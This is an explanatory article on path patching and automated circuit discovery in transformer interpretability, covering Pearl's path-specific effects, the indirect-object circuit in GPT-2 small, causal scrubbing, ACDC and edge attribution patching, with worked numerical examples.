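# Path patching and automated circuit discovery

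## Computational graphs, activation patching and the effect along one path

Path patching is a technique for finding out how the parts of a trained neural network affect one another. A researcher changes the signal along chosen connections inside the network, leaves the other connections as they were, and measures how the output changes. Automated circuit discovery uses an algorithm to choose the connections and run many such tests in search of a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one behaviour. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, and date from 2022 and 2023. The quantity they are based on comes from causal inference, the field that works out causes and effects from data and experiments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it in 2001 with examples from medicine and employment law.

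### A transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. Researchers call these vectors, as they pass through the layers, the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Every head and MLP reads the stream at that point, computes a vector and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and these determine the probability of each possible next token.

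Since components only add to the stream, the input of any component is the sum of the initial encoding of the text and the outputs of all earlier components. A normalisation step rescales the whole sum before each component reads it, so the terms are not perfectly independent. The network can be drawn as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small, which many of the early studies used, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so a head in the last layer has more than a hundred incoming edges. The graph has no loops because later layers never feed earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that a mask in these models also keeps activations at later positions from influencing those at earlier ones.

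An attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the position where it writes, and a key and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key sets a weight for each position, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values, passed through another linear map. An earlier component can therefore change which positions the head draws from, by affecting the query or the keys, or what the head carries over from them, by affecting the values. A detailed graph connects the earlier component to the head with three edges instead of one, for the query, the keys and the values.

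### Two inputs and one replaced value

A patching experiment needs two inputs. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives a typical pair, two sentences about Matthew and Robert at school. The researcher wants to explain the model's behaviour on the original input, which ends "Robert gave a ring to" and should be followed by "Matthew". The counterfactual input ends "Matthew gave a ring to" and should be followed by "Robert". The inputs are otherwise identical, so the experiment tracks only the information about who gives and who receives.

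The choice of prompt pair determines what activation patching can locate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows where the model stores the language of the text, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark.

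In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one input and saves the activations, then runs it on the other input but replaces one component's output with the saved value. The model recomputes everything downstream, and the researcher compares the new output with the unpatched one, repeating the process for each component. Copying counterfactual values into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying original values into the counterfactual run tests whether the component's original value is enough to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If a later component needs two signals at once, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

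Two measures of the output are common in this literature. The logit difference is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Matthew minus Robert. Components that raise both names' logits equally don't affect it, and since the residual stream is a sum, a component can easily shift it by a fixed amount. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most among the common measures, but warn that it can also rise because a patch has lowered the wrong answer's logit. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. It is the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q), where p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the patched model's. It is zero only when the two distributions agree.

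Logit difference and KL divergence can lead to different judgments of the same patch. Suppose the full model gives Matthew 80% and Robert 20%, and a patch changes the split to 95% and 5%. The logit difference rises from 1.39 to 2.94, which would count as better performance. But the KL divergence is 0.14 rather than zero, so the same change counts as a departure from the full model.

### Direct and relayed influence

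Activation patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it, so it may not show which path an effect takes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components A, B and C. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also reads A and boosts or dampens the signal. Patching either A or B changes C in both arrangements.

For example, suppose b = a in both arrangements, with c = 2b in the first and c = a + b in the second. Raising a by 1 raises c by 2 either way. Separately patching B to raise b by 1 would raise c by 2 in the first and by 1 in the second, so the effect sizes would reveal the wiring in a linear system this small. They rarely will in a transformer, because the components are not linear and A may have a hundred later components that read its output and also feed one another. Researchers also can't expect to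 find a component with a single route through it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that the residual stream gives every component a bypass, which for an attention head includes the other heads in its layer.

Two routes can also cancel each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the equations Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ. If a = −bc, changing X never changes Y, although X acts on Y both directly and through Z. The standard example in philosophy, discussed in Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects*, is a contraceptive pill that promotes thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but reduces it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. A component whose two routes cancel would appear to have no effect under activation patching.

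### Pearl's definition

To test for a direct effect, we can hold every intermediate variable constant, change the cause, and see whether the outcome changes. We can't isolate an indirect effect this way, because holding variables constant cannot disable a direct link from cause to outcome. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, solved this problem by letting different parts of a system respond to different values of the same cause.

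Write X for the cause, Y for the outcome and Z for what lies between them. Let x* be the reference value of X and x the new one. Y(x, z) is the value of Y when X is x and Z is z, and Z(x*) is the value that Z takes by itself when X is x*. Pearl distinguishes:

- the controlled direct effect, Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z), with Z at a value z that the experimenter picks;
- the natural direct effect, Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*), with Z at the value it would have had without the change;
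- the natural indirect effect, Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*), with X left at its reference value and Z moved to the value it would have had with the change.

Natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin supplied is not zero. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug cures the patient.

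Activation patching computes the natural indirect effect, with the prompt as the cause and the patched component as Z. The same number is the component's total effect, since the change spreads from the component along every available path. Terminology varies, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls Pearl's quantity the "pure indirect effect" and uses "natural indirect effect" for the loss when a component alone takes its alternative value. Vig and colleagues brought this kind of analysis to language models in 2020. They replaced "nurse" with "man" in the prompt "The nurse said that" and looked for the neurons and heads responsible for the change from "she" to "he". *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) notes that they did not consider paths.

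Pearl's Definition 8 extends the idea to any set of paths, specified by a subgraph g, which is a set of edges. Every variable keeps its own equation, but its inputs change. Along an edge in g, the variable receives its parent's current value, which responds to the change in X. Along an edge outside g, it receives the value the parent would have had under x*. The function f(pa) of the parents becomes f(pa(g), pa*(ḡ)), where ḡ is the set of edges outside g and the star marks reference values. The effect specific to g is the total effect of moving X from x* to x in this altered model. Path patching applies this definition to a neural network. In the later search algorithms, a circuit is such a subgraph.

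Pearl suspected that selecting the inputs that drive a mechanism, as his construction does, is a more fundamental causal operation than setting a variable, which controls the mechanism's output.

### A worked example

Take three equations, arranged like the graph with which Pearl illustrates the definition:

z = x, w = x + z, y = z × w.

X affects Y along three paths: X-Z-Y, X-W-Y and X-Z-W-Y. At the reference value x = 1, z is 1, w is 2 and y is 2. At x = 2, z is 2, w is 4 and y is 8, so the total effect is 6.

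The effect along X-Z-W-Y is the change in y when only W receives the new value z = 2. W still receives the old x, so w = 1 + 2 = 3. Y receives this new w and the old z, so y = 1 × 3 = 3, an increase of 1. The same method works for the other paths.

| Open route | x reaching W | z reaching W | w | z reaching Y | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| X-Z-W-Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
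| X-W-Y | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| X-Z-Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The three effects sum to 4, which is 2 less than the total effect. The difference is the product of the increases in z (1) and w (2), which appears only when both changes reach Y together and so belongs to no single route. If y were z + w, each of the three effects would be 1 and the total would be 3, because the contributions of the routes add up in a linear model.

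Activation patching on Z, with x left at 1, gives z = 2, w = 3 and y = 6. The effect of 4 combines 2 along X-Z-Y, 1 along X-Z-W-Y and 1 from the interaction between the two paths.

The path effects also depend on the starting point. Going down from x = 2 to x = 1, the effects along X-Z-Y, X-W-Y and X-Z-W-Y are −4, −2 and −2, which sum to −8, while the total effect is −6. An exact decomposition has to combine effects from both directions, as Pearl shows for direct and indirect effects. Opening X-Z-Y from the reference state adds 2, and closing the other two routes in the fully changed state removes 4, which together account for the total of 6. Where causes interact, it is therefore misleading to read a path-specific effect as a share of the total. Weinberger concludes that in such cases it is best understood as the way a path would transmit a particular change if the other paths did not transmit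 it.

### The recanting witness

We can calculate all of this because we know the equations. A medical researcher has trial data instead, and Pearl noted that in a graph like this one, data cannot in general determine the effect along X-Z-W-Y, even when no hidden factor influences two variables at once. He left open the question of which sets of paths have effects that data can determine.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, showed when experimental data can determine the effect along chosen routes. They call an intermediate node a recanting witness if the change reaches it along an open route and it has both an open and a blocked route onward to the outcome. The name reflects that the node behaves as if the cause had changed along one route and as if it had not along the other. If the graph contains such a node, even the results of every possible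 experiment on the population cannot determine the effect. Experiments suffice when there is no such node and each hidden factor influences only one variable. In the worked example, Z is a recanting witness for X-Z-W-Y and X-Z-Y, but not for X-W-Y, because no change reaches Z when only that route is open.

Their proof compares two imaginary populations, each made up of three equally common types of people. In the first, treatment changes a response R in everyone, turning it on in one type and off in the other two. In the second, R is always on in one type and always off in another, and treatment turns it off in the third. In both populations, a trial would find R on in two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people.

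Now suppose R affects the outcome both directly and through a variable V that copies it, and the outcome occurs if either signal is on or a fair coin lands heads. When only the route through V is open, V responds to treatment while the direct link carries the untreated value of R. In the first population, at least one of the two signals is always on, so the outcome is certain. In the second, both are off in a third of people, so the probability of the outcome is 5/6. The path-specific results differ even though no experiment can distinguish the two populations.

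The trial does not measure the same person's response under both treatments. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, call such quantities "cross-world" because nobody can receive two levels of a treatment at the same time.

A neural network can be run on both inputs to obtain these joint responses. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) had already named logic gates in a digital circuit, which are similar to the parts of a network, as units for which one might construct them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that this is possible because the network has no extra randomness inside it, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. (For networks that do use random noise, *The Hydra Effect* suggests treating the sources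 of noise as further inputs.) The researcher runs x = 2 and records z = 2, runs x = 1 and records z = 1, and then computes w and y from whichever recorded values the chosen path requires. The answer is exact for that pair of inputs and requires no statistical assumptions. However, the computation uses states that the network never reaches by itself. In the worked example, w is always twice z when the network runs normally, but the test of X-Z-W-Y combines z = 1 with w = 3.

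### Fixing variables and setting edges

Philosophers of causation have a test for causal paths that doesn't require split signals. James Woodward defines a contributing cause in *Making Things Happen* (2003), and McCain's *Interventionism Defended* (2015) quotes the definition in full. X is a contributing cause of Y if every link on some path from X to Y is a direct causal relationship, and some intervention on X changes Y when all variables "that are not on this path are fixed at some value".

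In the worked example, this test works well for two of the routes. For X-Z-Y, y rises from 2 to 4 with W held at 2. For X-W-Y, y rises from 2 to 3 with Z held at 1. For X-Z-W-Y, every variable lies on the path, so none can be held fixed. The change then passes along every route, and the test returns the total effect of 6. It cannot separate X-Z-W-Y from X-Z-Y, because Z lies on both and fixing it would block both.

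A route can even pass the test when it carries no effect. Suppose x can only be 1 or 2, and w equals x plus the amount, if any, by which z exceeds 2. Z is still a direct cause of W, because an experimenter could set it to 3. Changing x from 1 to 2 still changes y. So X-Z-W-Y meets both of Woodward's conditions, although no change in x ever travels from Z to W. The definition is meant to settle whether X contributes to Y at all, and it gives the correct result here. A researcher who wants to know which connections in a network carry a signal needs a stricter test.

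Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen arrange interventions in a hierarchy. A node intervention sets a variable to one value for all the variables that depend directly on it. An edge intervention sets the value for only one of them, and another may receive a conflicting value. Their example is a nicotine-free cigarette. If smoking harms the heart only through nicotine, such a cigarette has the same effect on the heart as not smoking, while the other effects of smoking remain. A path intervention is more general still, and sets the source of a path to some value for that path alone.

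In these terms, the effect along X-Z-W-Y requires a path intervention, with x = 2 along that path and x = 1 along the others. In a population, this intervention cannot be reduced to a simpler one, because each person's Z would respond to x = 2 in its own unknown way. In a network, the researcher has recorded Z's response, which is 2. The path intervention therefore becomes an ordinary edge intervention that sets the edge from Z to W to 2 and keeps the edge from Z to Y at 1, giving y = 3 as before.

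## Path patching: testing connections chosen by hand

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used interventions of this kind, which they called path patching, to trace how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Across 100,000 generated sentences of this type, the model ranks the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, and the indirect object's logit is higher by 3.56 on average.

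The counterfactual input keeps the sentence template but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out one answer.

### Four runs of the model

The researcher picks a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. The procedure then takes four runs:

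1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and record every activation.
2. Run it on the original input and record every activation.
3. Run it on the original input again, with the sender's output switched to its counterfactual value and every other head frozen at its original value. Recompute the MLPs and normalisation steps, and save the value that each receiver would have taken.
4. Run it on the original input once more, with the sender back at its original value and only the receivers set to their saved values. Recompute everything else and compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

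A small example shows what the third and fourth runs do. Let the sender be h, with an MLP m = 2h, another head p = h, a receiver r = h + m + p and an output y = r + h. On the original input h is 1, so m = 2, p = 1, r = 4 and y = 5. On the counterfactual input h is 3. In the third run m rises to 6 while p stays frozen at 1, so r is 3 + 6 + 1 = 10. In the fourth run h returns to 1 and r is set to 10, which gives y = 11, an effect of 6. Activation patching on h would give y = 15, an effect of 10, because the change would also reach y through p and through the direct link from h.

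Between sender and receiver, the change can travel directly or through any chain of MLPs, but not through another head. The receiver gets the new value of any MLP on the way, while everything else gets that MLP's old value. After the receiver, the change can take any route to the output except through another receiver, since each receiver keeps its saved value. Path patching measures Pearl's path-specific effect for all these routes together.

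Wang and colleagues therefore count effects that pass through MLPs as direct effects. They chose to study the heads and to treat the MLPs as part of the connections between them, even though the MLPs clearly contribute to the task. Ablating any single MLP other than the first left the model good at the task, but ablating all the MLPs after the first destroyed its performance.

The first two runs can be reused for every sender, and each sender needs two more, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one set of receivers takes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 runs for each pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over more than 200 pairs.

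### From the answer back to the names

The trace starts at the output and works backwards. The first receiver is the final residual stream at the last word. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer 9, head 6, and so on, counting from zero) strongly lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, Mary in the example. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads because they also copy the names they attend to. When the early representation of a name was passed through one of these heads' output maps, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference, because these heads lower the logits of the names they attend to. The suggested explanation, still a guess, is that they hedge the model's prediction to limit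 its loss when it is wrong.

The name movers' preference for Mary over John could come from their queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the queries because the values seemed to just copy names, and Mary comes so early in the sentence that the key there probably holds little about the task. Path patching into the queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When all four were patched at once, the name movers shifted attention from Mary towards the first John, so these heads normally suppress attention to the subject (S). They are called S-inhibition heads.

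These heads attend mostly to the second John. To find out what information they pass on, Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching with sentences that changed the repeated name or the position of its first occurrence. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and the name variable is 0 for a random name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. With both signals inverted, the logit difference was −3.16, so John's logit exceeded Mary's by almost as much as Mary's had originally exceeded John's.

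But the S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first John, so they must get its position from something that earlier heads wrote at the second John. Path patching into their values found four such heads. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second John back to the first. The other two attend to "went", the word after the first John, as induction heads do. Induction heads normally continue repeated text by promoting B after "A B ... A". They depend on a previous-token head, which records at B that A came before it, so that the induction head can find B when A appears again. Path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" found two heads, 2.2 and 4.11, that attend mainly to the previous token.

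Wang and colleagues then tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from sentences where the position signal was altered caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The induction heads here act as pointers to an earlier position, which is not the role researchers first described for them.

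Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys added three heads with more diffuse versions of the same attention patterns. Another eight are backup heads, which take over when the name movers are ablated, bringing the total to 26. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside this circuit, using averages over counterfactual sentences, the logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of its original 3.56. The circuit includes each head only at certain word positions, so it contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

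The 87% is stronger evidence for the choice of heads than for the connections between them. The test removed whole heads but left all connections among the remaining heads intact, including those the trace did not cover. It also left every MLP in place.

A separate test supports the mechanism. If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, then repeating Mary should cause errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the final clause made the model rank John above Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

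*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* repeated the trace on a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, and found the same kinds of head, except that the most important single head was now a negative one, which attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers its logit. The same procedure on another task, naming the colour of one object in a list, gave a circuit that shared 25 of its 32 heads (78%) with the first. GPT-2 Medium is poor at the colour task, and its inhibition heads were active there but spread their signal over all the colours. Adjusting four heads to act as they do in the names task raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap alone, because the circuit for one task could be used to predict correctly how to repair the other.

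### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues' procedure measures one group of connections at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* extends it to test a complete explanation, which is a set of important paths from input to output. The researcher feeds the original input to the important paths and the counterfactual input to all the others. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same. In the earlier experiment, the researcher instead patched the connection of interest and looked for a large change in the output.

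The example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each with a skip connection that adds its input to its output:

A(x) = f₀(x) + x, and G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x).

Both the second layer and the output use A, so replacing it would affect both. The solution is to copy it, together with everything upstream, so that each user has a copy of its own. Repeating this for every shared part gives each path its own input:

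f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

The four inputs correspond to the four paths: through both layers, through the second only, through the first only, and through neither. To test whether the second layer ignores the output of the first, the researcher sets x₃ to the counterfactual input and the other three to the original.

Suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a², with an original input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 2. The original output is 3² + 3 = 12 and the counterfactual output is 6² + 6 = 42. Changing only x₃ to 2 gives (4 + 1)² + 2 + 1 = 28. This is 16 more than the original output, but under the hypothesis it should not have changed, so the second layer does use the first layer's output.

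The average unexplained effect is the mean of this discrepancy over many pairs of inputs. The discrepancy can be an absolute difference, as here, or a KL divergence. Dividing by the average total effect, which is the discrepancy when every path receives the counterfactual input, gives a score:

proportion explained = (1 − average unexplained effect / average total effect) × 100%.

In the example this is 1 − 16/30, or about 47%. The score is 100% if all paths count as important, and it can fall below zero if patching moves the output further than replacing the whole input would. Because the discrepancy is never negative, an error on one prompt can't cancel an error on another. Errors can cancel in Wang and colleagues' 87%, since it compares two averages.

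All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later component averages their outputs. With one shared counterfactual input, the average is a value the network could produce without patching, but with three different inputs it generally isn't, and later layers may behave unusually as a result. Sharing the input also means that two paths whose effects cancel can count as unimportant together, even though patching either one alone would change the output.

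### What the induction heads read

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* applied this test to induction heads in a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Head 0.0 was a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. Given the song lyric "I missed you so bad I missed you so", the model predicts "bad" next. In the standard account, head 0.0 records at "bad" that the previous word was "so", and an induction head at the second "so" uses this information to attend to "bad" and copy it to the output.

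The output measure was the loss on each token, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. An explanation scores 0% if it does no better than treating both induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% if it reproduces the loss on every token. The study tested the standard account and then added to it step by step.

| Hypothesis | What the induction heads use | Explained |
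|---|---|---|
| Initial | Query and value read their own token directly; key reads only head 0.0 | 28.2% |
| Positional | Query and value also read their own token through first-layer heads; key reads the previous token through any of them | 48.6% |
| Long | Query and key draw on a window of three tokens | 55.2% |
| Final | Key of head 1.5 also reads the token at its own position | 73.5% |

The positional step helped because several first-layer heads partly attend to their own position. Their output is then a transformed copy of the token, which the second layer has evidently learned to use. In separate tests, the value hypothesis rose from 64.1% to 86.2% and the query hypothesis from 48.7% to 72.6%, but the key hypothesis hardly improved. This suggested that the key used more than one earlier token, which the long hypothesis allowed for. The model may therefore match phrases of two or more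 tokens before it copies what came next.

Last, the researchers looked at individual tokens where the patched model had a different loss from the original. In an article that mentioned the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival", the original model wrongly predicted "Folk" the second time, and the patched model, being worse at induction, did better on "Jazz". However, the patched model did worse on repeated names such as "Newport". The researchers concluded that head 1.5 also performs what they called "parroting", which raises the probability of earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. The results for the long hypothesis fit this reading, since it explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps but only 46% on uncommon tokens that repeat.

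A higher score by itself is weak evidence, since adding paths will usually raise it. The more useful result is that the standard account left over 70% of the effect unexplained, even though it looks convincing from the attention patterns. The scores also show only where the behaviour occurs. The claim that the added paths carry parroting is an interpretation, based on the pattern of errors and on the head's repeated attention to certain names.

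### Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, place path patching in a general theory of how a simple algorithm can describe a complicated network. The theory's basic operation is the interchange intervention, another name for activation patching. Path patching uses this operation recursively. The first intervention computes the receiver's value, taking the sender's value from the counterfactual input and the frozen components' values from the original input. The second intervention puts the computed value into the receiver.

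In this theory the researcher can make the same swap in the network and in the proposed algorithm, then check that both outputs change in the same way. For example, if an algorithm for the names task has a variable for the repeated name, changing that variable should change the answer predictably. Path patching needs no such variable because its hypotheses are only about where information travels.

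*Causal Scrubbing*, from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues did their work, tests claims about what components compute. Its hypothesis is a human-readable graph whose nodes correspond to parts of the network. Suppose the input is a list of numbers and one component supposedly checks whether the first number is greater than 3. A list that begins with 5 and one that begins with 8 both pass this check, so replacing the component's activation on one list with its activation on the other should not worsen the network's performance if the hypothesis is right. The algorithm makes such replacements throughout the network. For components that supposedly don't matter, it uses activations from random inputs.

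Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis makes no claim about which inputs are equivalent. The important paths always receive the original input, so a researcher could misdescribe what those paths compute and still get a perfect score. But each test needs only two inputs, while causal scrubbing generally needs many more. Causal scrubbing can't exclude every wrong hypothesis either, as Redwood Research acknowledges, because it checks whether a component treats the right inputs alike but not how the component represents them.

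### The number of paths

Someone still has to choose which paths to test, because there are too many to try them all. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it, which makes 13 × 2 = 26 options. Over 12 layers this gives 26¹², or about 95 million billion paths, even without distinguishing word positions or query, key and value inputs. Evaluating a single hypothesis is feasible because all the copies of a component that receive the same inputs have the same value, so the software computes it only once.

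Tracing backwards avoids most of this work, because each stage tests only connections into heads that the researcher has already found. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to search for single paths from input to output. The search starts at the logits and extends a partial path only if that path's effect exceeds a threshold. It assumes that no extension has a larger effect than the partial path itself, which can be false when the effects of two extensions cancel. On the names task, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges.

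Researchers continue to trace circuits in stages. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used path patching to identify four successive groups of heads that track objects through a text as their situation changes. For a related task, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) used a five-stage trace to select 38 of a model's 672 heads. The circuit reached an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. To reduce computation, *APP* (2025) first prunes heads that seem irrelevant to the task, then runs path patching on the rest.

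The simplest way to automate the choice is to rank components by their individual effects. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* did this for GPT-2 small on prompts that end in an unfinished range of numbers, such as "The organization estimates that 40-". Counting only paths through the two highest-ranked of the model's 144 heads as important recovered 72.8% of the effect, and using the top eight recovered 98.0%. The researchers offered this ranking as a rough starting point because it scores each head alone and can miss heads that matter only in combination.

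## ACDC and faster algorithms that search for a circuit

In a manual trace, the researcher decides at every stage which connections to test and which effects are large enough to follow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm that automates these decisions. The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the graph's level of detail.

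### How ACDC works

ACDC takes a graph of the model, a set of original and counterfactual inputs, and a threshold τ.

1. Start with the full graph as the current subgraph.
2. Order the nodes from output to input, so that each node comes before the nodes that feed it.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Give the edge its value on the counterfactual input, leave all earlier deletions in place, and run the model on the original input.
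4. Measure the KL divergence of the result from the full model's output, averaged over the prompts. If it is less than τ above that of the current subgraph, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

The edges that remain are the circuit. A deleted edge always carries the value it has on the counterfactual input. The circuit's output is therefore the output of Pearl's altered model, with the remaining edges as the set g and the counterfactual input as the reference. Subtracting the full model's output on the counterfactual input from the circuit's output gives the circuit's path-specific effect.

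The equations from the earlier example, z = x, w = x + z and y = z × w, show how the threshold works. Let x = 2 be the original input and x = 1 the counterfactual, and use the distance of y from its original value of 8 in place of the KL divergence. With a threshold of 3, ACDC makes these decisions:

| Edge tested | y without it | Error | Rise in error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | Keep |
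| Z-Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | Keep |
| Z-W | 6 | 2 | 2 | Delete |
| X-W | 4 | 4 | 2 | Delete |
| X-Z | 2 | 6 | 2 | Delete |

Each deletion adds only 2 to the error, but after the third, nothing in the circuit depends on the original input, and y has its counterfactual value of 2. With a threshold of 1, ACDC keeps all five edges, because removing any one of them from the full graph raises the error by at least 2. No threshold gives a useful result between these two, because ACDC keeps every edge at thresholds of 2 or below and loses the whole effect above 2.

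Small losses can accumulate because step 4 compares each candidate with the current subgraph. After n deletions, the total divergence can be almost n times the threshold, so a researcher has to check the final circuit as a whole. The order in which ACDC tests the edges into a node can also change the results, as Conmy and colleagues found in one case.

### Tests against circuits found by hand

Conmy and colleagues tested whether ACDC could recover circuits that other researchers had already traced by hand. One task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number greater than 17. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit and covered all five of its component types, but they were only about a quarter of the 262 edges in the researchers' reconstruction of that circuit. This run used the difference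 in probability between right and wrong numbers as its metric, rather than the KL divergence.

On the names task, a run that used the KL divergence found nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The run took 8 minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor, using 50 sentences from a single template and a graph without separate edges for queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges in a more detailed graph sometimes took several hours.

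For a broader comparison, the researchers adapted two older methods for shrinking or probing networks. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches components on or off, balancing accuracy against the number of components kept. Head importance scoring ranks components by how sensitive the output is to each one and keeps the highest-ranked. The researchers varied each method's settings and plotted the share of the manual circuit's edges it found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under the resulting ROC curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing.

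| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |

The older methods select whole components, so a comparison of edges favours ACDC. But ACDC also came first on all three tasks in a comparison of components. These results used the KL divergence and counterfactual values, and other choices could change the ranking.

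The manual circuits are uncertain. Wang and colleagues tested which heads belong to their circuit but did not test each connection. Conmy and colleagues therefore built an edge-level version by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next group that reads from it. Including the MLPs, this version has 1,041 edges, some of which are probably unnecessary.

In the Python task, a small model has to predict the next parameter name in a function's documentation. The full model's logit difference averages 0.48 in favour of the right name, but the 37-edge manual circuit averages −1.6, which means it usually scores a wrong name higher. ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles the manual one and does about as badly, at −1.7. A larger ACDC circuit of 258 edges scores 0.58. The area of 0.982 therefore measures agreement with the earlier researchers' circuit, and a method could score well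 on it while missing much of what the task requires.

Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that didn't need a manually identified circuit. They applied the three methods to a small model that performs induction and to a "reset" version with scrambled weights, which should contain no induction circuit. With zeros as replacement values, both older methods could still find subgraphs that seemed to work in the scrambled model, which suggests that they are more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

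### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from a sender u to a receiver v the score

(u′ − u) · ∂L/∂v,

where u and u′ are the sender's outputs on the original and counterfactual inputs, L is the measure of performance, and ∂L/∂v is its gradient at the receiver's input. The gradient gives the rate at which L changes when that input changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full change in the sender's output estimates the effect of patching the edge.

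Two forward passes give the outputs of every sender, and one backward pass, the calculation used to train networks, gives all the gradients. The researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute size of their scores and keeps as many of the top-ranked edges as desired. Conmy and colleagues had used the same product for whole components in their version of head importance scores.

In the worked example, EAP is exact for four of the five edges, because y changes linearly when only one of them changes. For X-Z, the gradient at x = 2 is 6 and z falls by 1, so the score is −6, but y actually falls from 8 to 3, a change of −5. EAP overstates the effect because z affects y through two paths whose values are multiplied together, so the gradient shrinks as z falls.

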